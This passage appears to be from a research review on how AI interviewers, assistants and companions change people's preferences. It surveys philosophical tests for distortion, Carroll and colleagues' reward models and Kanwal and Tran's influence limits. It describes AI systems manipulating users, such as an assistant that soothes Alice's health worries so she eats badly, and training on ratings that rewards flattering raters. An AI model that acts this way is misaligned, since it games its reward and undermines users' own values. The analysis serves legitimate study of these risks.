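To test whether an AI interviewer helps people find values they already hold or supplies new ones, researchers could vary what the AI emphasizes. They would recruit people facing a real decision and, some weeks before the interviews, ask them about their values in several formats and about important choices they had made. The AI would not see the answers. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to an interviewer that asks more about achievement, an interviewer that asks more about relationships, or a fixed list of written questions with no AI. A month later, everyone would judge new dilemmas alone. Finally, the researchers would reveal what each interviewer had emphasized and ask people whether they still stood by their conclusions.

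If an AI interviewer helps people find their values, they should reach similar conclusions whether it focuses on achievement or relationships, and those conclusions should fit past choices that the AI never saw. If it supplies the values, people's conclusions should shift toward its focus. Suppose 70% of people put their career first after the achievement interview, but only 40% do so after the relationship interview. Then for at least 30% of people, the answer depended on which interview they got. Some of them may have had no settled ranking, since people often construct preferences while answering. An honest interviewer would tell these people that they seem undecided.

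Comparing people's answers before and after a single kind of interview wouldn't show whether the interview distorted their values, because a change can also be a discovery. The person with the job offer changed their principle because they noticed a real inconsistency. Two AI interviewers could also agree because they share a bias. The AI in Yun and colleagues' study tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. If people who answered the written questions alone cared more about tradition than those who talked to either AI, the AIs' agreement would be weak evidence that they had identified people's values correctly.

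## Telling a clarified preference from a distorted one

An experiment that varied an AI interviewer's emphasis could show that the AI had changed people's values, but not whether the change was bad. The person with the job offer revised a principle because it was inconsistent. If an assistant had instead talked up careers until the person stopped thinking about their partner, the change might have been just as large, and the person might have been just as pleased with it.

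So far, the test for distortion has been whether the person would reject the preference on informed reflection. Other tests depend on how the preference arose, whether the person could have stopped the change, or what would have happened without the AI. These tests mostly give the same result for brainwashing, but they give different results when someone has gradually come to rely on a chatbot.

### Asking people whether they approve

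The simplest test is to show someone how their values changed and ask whether they approve. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test among five limits they propose for AI that shapes preferences. They ask whether the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather things had gone differently in some readily available way. This lets the person affected decide, and it explains why people rarely resent their education, since someone who hated piano practice at nine may be grateful for it at thirty.

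However, the AI may have helped to produce the preferences people end up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an assistant to help her eat well. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than constantly encouraging her to eat better. It soothes her worries, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses the influence, but the Alice who asked for help might have found this outcome horrifying.

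We could ask Alice to reflect under better conditions, perhaps with the medical facts and a week away from the assistant. That would help if her approval depended on a mistake about her health, but much less if the assistant had changed how much she cares about her health, because she could then know all the facts and still approve.

Many fields define a person's true interests as what they would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people instead feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Such a person might trust what they said in tears more than what they wrote in a list a week later. Franklin and colleagues therefore think the right conditions for reflection depend on a person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what their own preferences should be, although they add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't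 automatically override a strong ordinary one. This approach respects differences between people, but an AI could change someone's meta-preferences too.

### Sour grapes

If approval can come from the influence itself, perhaps the history of a preference is a better guide. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (first published in 1983), Elster (2016) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the available options. If a just society gives people what they want, the fox loses nothing by being denied the grapes. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. A preface to Elster's book adds that if people's preferences adapted endlessly, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction couldn't guide our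 decisions.

AI companions could produce preferences like the fox's. Someone might move to a town where they know nobody, confide in a chatbot because it is available, and decide after a year that friendship is overrated. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that people turn to AI for emotional support mainly because it is accessible, and that those who do so often lack human support.

But adapting to circumstances can be sensible. A runner who ruins a knee and learns to love swimming isn't deceived about anything. The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to tell good adaptive preferences from bad ones, which brings back the problem with endorsement.

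*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If second-order desires always had authority over first-order ones, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman finds this implausible, and the reluctance does seem more the woman's own than the wish to be rid of it.

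Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which people deliberately shape what they want to fit what they can have. The runner may have done this. Colburn agrees that the two differ, but doesn't think the difference is just that one process is conscious and the other isn't. People become hungry and sleepy without planning to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for yourself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for yourself requires that you would judge the thing valuable if you reflected on it, and that your reflection is free of influences that make the decision less your own. Covert influences, which explain your preference only as long as you don't know about them, violate the second condition. The fox in the fable can't think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and still believe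 they are sour.

Colburn borrows another example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Viewers who learn about the trick may still want ice cream, but they must either find some other reason for wanting it or regard the desire as a craving someone planted in them.

This suggests testing a preference influenced by AI by telling people exactly what influenced them and seeing whether they still hold it. For example, a user might learn that their AI companion is affectionate because raters liked affectionate answers, and say that they like affection too. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment includes value judgments that aren't authentically a person's own, and it needs a test like this to give "authentically" a meaning. Franklin and colleagues use Colburn's account to argue that people also have preferences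 about how their preferences form. On this view, preferences may permissibly change through learning and character planning, but not through manipulation or induced addiction.

Disclosure can fail as a test, though. Warning people about biased writing assistants did not reduce the assistants' influence on their opinions. Under Colburn's definition, taken literally, that influence would not be covert, because it was just as strong after the warning. But participants may not have thought the warning applied to them, so researchers would need to check that they believed it did. Colburn also claims only that independence requires a lack of covert influence, and leaves open whether that is enough. A disclosure test would not detect the influence of an AI that openly nagged someone every evening until they gave in.

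### The ability to turn back

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems must not cause illegitimate value change or prevent legitimate value change. In Ammann's account, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produced it, not on whether the new values are good.

She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members appreciate it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps offering and becomes obsessed. Since they all end up with the same value, any difference in legitimacy must come from how they came to hold it.

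Ammann's standard is self-determination, meaning how far the person drove the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case is borderline. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz, and the platform served its owner's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

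This standard explains what went wrong for Alice better than endorsement does. She chose to get help with her diet but not to have her worries soothed away, and the assistant gave her no chance to object.

Yet some good changes don't meet this standard. Parents shape their children's values long before the children can direct that process. An adult may also deliberately give up the ability to turn back, like a gambler who asks a casino to ban him for life. Ammann calls the standard a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. She also accepts that insisting on legitimacy would rule out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

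Ammann's second claim is that an AI can wrong people by keeping them as they are, because the freedom to revise one's values is part of the freedom to shape one's life. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people express a value as an explicit measure, they focus on the measure and become worse at noticing what it leaves out. For example, a student who cares about learning may start to chase grades and forget about curiosity.

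AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing the stated measure more effectively. A manager reading job applications might notice an odd one and realize the firm had been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that screens applications by the firm's existing criteria would reject that application. In another of Ammann's examples, George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant works only from what he already values, he is less likely to discover something that changes him, and no test for unwanted influence would detect this problem.

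The second claim also needs limits. Every suggestion leaves out thousands of others, so George's assistant hasn't wronged him merely by not mentioning a particular hobby. The complaint is stronger if George asked for something unlike his usual interests, or if he relies on the assistant so much that he no longer hears about hobbies from anyone else.

### Compared with what?

Another test compares how a person's values developed with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define any difference between the two as the AI's influence.

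It is unclear what "nothing" means here. A lonely person who talks to a companion every evening might otherwise have called a friend, watched television or used another company's chatbot. The companion may look harmful compared with calling a friend but helpful compared with watching television. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting and suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. A baseline of life without AI also becomes harder to estimate as more people use AI, because the friend may be getting advice from a chatbot too.

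Even a perfect baseline shows only how much the AI changed someone, and a large change can be good. A heavy drinker who stops with the help of an AI coach ends up very different from the person they would have been. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

### An AI that changes its own judge

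Computer scientists usually model an AI agent as something that takes actions and earns a reward for each one under a fixed rule. In alignment research, which tries to make AI act as people want, the rule represents a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues' model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets the AI's actions change the rule as well. It adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the AI. At each step, the current situation, θ and the AI's action determine how likely each next situation and each next θ is. The AI's total score is:

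total score = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + ...

R_θ is the score the person would give a step if their state of mind were θ. The usual model has only one θ, but here someone has to choose which θ to use for each step.

Suppose a person can spend two months confiding either in friends or in an AI companion. They rate confiding in friends 6 a month, and it leaves their values unchanged. By their original values, they rate confiding in the companion 5 a month, but after the first month their values have changed and they rate it 9 a month.

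If we score each month by the values the person holds at the time, the companion gets 5 + 9 = 14 and the friends get 6 + 6 = 12. If we use the original values throughout, the companion gets 5 + 5 = 10 and the friends get 12. If we use the values the person ends up with, the companion gets 9 + 9 = 18 and the friends still get 12, because confiding in friends leaves the person's values unchanged.

We can't tell from the numbers which method is right. Carroll and colleagues show this by keeping a model's mathematics the same and changing the story. We can do the same by replacing the companion with a choir that a shy person is reluctant to join. The choir scores 5 by their original values and 9 by the values they hold after singing in it for a month. Many people who trusted the original values when judging the companion would trust the later ones when judging the choir.

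Month-by-month scoring rewards an AI for making people easier to please, even though it seems fair because it always consults the person as they are. Over one month the companion loses to the friends, 5 to 6, but over two it wins, and its lead then grows by 3 points a month. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the original person ever could, influence becomes the best strategy over a long enough period. A low initial score only delays this. If the companion's first month had scored −100, it would still overtake the friends in month 37.

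Scoring by the original values has different problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, an AI that served his original values would draw him back in whenever he started to lose interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that served this ambition would push him to become one, even though he would then hate the life.

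Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts. The table shows how each applies to the friends and the companion, with the friends as what happens if the AI does nothing.

| Objective | What counts | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The values held at each moment | Companion | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The values held at the end | Companion | Ignores all earlier objections |
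| Initial reward | The values held at the start | Friends | Can lock people into old values |
| Natural shifts reward | The values people would have developed without the AI | Friends | Gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Friends | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current values, ignoring the future | Friends | Can favour clickbait, whose costs come later |
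| Privileged reward | One set of values that someone has judged correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Friends | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious. ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, comes closest to a guarantee, because no version of the person would judge that the AI had made things worse. But it would rule out the choir, since the shy person, going by their original values, would rate it below staying at home. Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice.

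These results come from small invented examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows everyone's possible values and how they change, while real developers face the harder problem of not knowing this. The analysis still helps explain some familiar behaviour. Training on human ratings resembles scoring by final values because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an assistant can earn a good rating by winning the rater over, including with flattery.

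People help friends through changes of heart without a theory of whose values count, usually in ways the friends find acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic that an AI could learn to make similar compromises.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran offer one such compromise, which is to accept that AI will influence people and limit how much. They measure the gap between someone's preferences with the AI and under a baseline:

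Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the AI], E[θₜ under the baseline])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over the different ways things could turn out, and d is a measure of distance. An acceptable AI must meet two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + ... + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every time t

The gaps must not add up to more than a total budget, B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δₘₐₓ. Suppose we measure each month, on a ten-point scale, how strongly someone prefers a chatbot to friends, and set B at 10 and δₘₐₓ at 3. If a companion raises the preference by 2 points for six months, the gaps add up to 12 points, which exceeds the budget even though each gap is below the cap. A companion that raises it by 6 points for one month, after which the effect disappears, exceeds the cap but stays within the budget.

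The cap limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any moment. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed, but someone could still move the full 3 points overnight. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap could grow from one month to the next.

These limits can be applied without deciding which version of the person is right, and if the AI's influence turns out to be bad, they will have kept it small. But they restrict good and bad influence equally, so an AI reading tutor would soon exceed them unless the baseline included a human teacher. Kanwal and Tran do not propose values for B or δₘₐₓ, and they present both as modelling decisions that involve judgments about what is acceptable.

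Their other limits address some of these gaps. An AI should not worsen conflicts between someone's immediate wants and deeper commitments, as when a parent takes on extra work to support a family and then never sees them. It should not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. And when it is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open. The rule about facts would prohibit Alice's assistant from telling her that fast food was harmless, but not from merely persuading her to worry less.

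### Which self should decide?

Before some experiences, you can't know what an informed version of yourself would want. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, summarizes the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that a new experience can teach people something they couldn't have learned without it and can also change their point of view. In the standard example, someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully know what being a parent will be like, and may care about different things afterwards. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational person who foresees such a change should decide based only on their present preferences.

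People's later judgments may not settle whether a preference was clarified or distorted. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider the principle that people are the best judges of whether a choice made them better off. For transformative choices, this principle may give no unique answer, because people might be happy with either option. The person who kept confiding in friends and the person who turned to the companion could both sincerely say they had chosen well. Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might help decide between the options, although such different lives are hard to compare.

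A transformation can also happen too slowly for anyone to notice a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives love as an example. Having coffee with someone isn't transformative, and neither is having dinner with them after that. A companion app could work the same way. This is a problem for Ammann's standard, because a person may be free to stop every evening but have no particular reason to stop on any one of them. Kanwal and Tran's budget handles this case better because it adds up the small gaps.

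Perhaps the choice should reflect the values of more than one self. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and gives each one's values some weight. In the two-month example, let w be the weight of the original values and 1 − w the weight of the changed ones. The companion then scores 10w + 18(1 − w), or 18 − 8w. If the changed person would still rate friends 6 a month, the friends score 12 whatever the weights. The friends therefore score higher than the companion only if the original values get more than three-quarters of the weight.

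It is hard to say how much weight each self should get. Few adults think they should drive trains because they wanted to at seven, but most think that a promise they made last year still counts. The present self has to make the choice, but later selves may live with most of the consequences. Giving weight to future selves creates a particular problem with AI companions, because a companion helps to create the future self whose approval counts in its favor. The selves' scores may not be comparable either. Someone who gave a 6 before changing and a 9 afterwards might be more satisfied, or might just have become more generous with high numbers.

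### The shift toward AI confidants

These tests give different results for a change found in Shi and colleagues' study. After a month of using ChatGPT, more people said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues, and fewer said they would choose a human.

Most of the people who changed would probably endorse the change, though the researchers didn't ask them. In the laboratory experiments, people found AI more supportive than they had expected. But those experiments also give a reason to be wary of endorsement. Participants who had originally asked for an AI rated the conversation more highly than those who hadn't, even though a language model graded the AI's replies to both groups as equally empathic. Perhaps people who like AI are more likely to ask for it, or choosing it makes them like it more. If choosing has this effect, approval would grow with every choice, even if the support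 never improved.

The way people came to prefer ChatGPT looks mostly acceptable. They can know that they prefer it because they tried it and it helped, and still stand by that preference, so the influence wasn't covert. The preference would be more suspect if the help consisted of ChatGPT agreeing with everything they told it, and people who got more validation did tend to choose ChatGPT more.

The study's participants volunteered and could leave, which is some evidence of self-determination. Ordinary users may have less control over how the change begins. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, which found that people mostly began getting emotional support by accident while using general assistants for something else, making them more like Finley than Daniel.

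Ammann's second claim raises a more serious concern. In the laboratory, talking to a stranger eased people's fear of being judged, but someone who takes every worry to an AI may never find this out. The AI wouldn't have to say anything false about people, so Kanwal and Tran's rule about factual errors would not apply. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage users to contact other people when a conversation turns emotional.

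The comparison with life without the AI depends on the baseline. A month of personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by about 13 percentage points compared with a month of impersonal ones. The effect might be larger compared with a month of daily talks with a kind stranger. For someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody, the more important question is whether they are better off, which can't be determined from the study. Kanwal and Tran's limits can't be used to decide whether 13 points is too much, because nobody has set how much change they should allow. An average shift of that size might also mean that about one person in eight had changed their answer completely.

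Evidence about welfare could help to tell whether a preference has been clarified or distorted, but it is weak so far. For example, Zhang and colleagues could not show that chatbot use caused lower wellbeing.

The same answer on the final survey could therefore be a clarified preference for one person and sour grapes for another. Someone with good friends who tries ChatGPT and finds it easier to talk to has learned something about what they like. Someone who had nobody to call, and now says they don't need anyone, may only have adapted to being alone. The working definition of distortion can distinguish these cases only if "informed" reflection includes recent experience of both options, because Paul's argument suggests that a description of friendship may not be enough. Researchers could offer people a month of regular conversation with a willing human listener and a month with an AI, in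 random order, explain how the AI was trained, and then ask which they wanted to keep. Still choosing the AI would be strong evidence of a clarified preference, unless the group's answers depended on which month came last.
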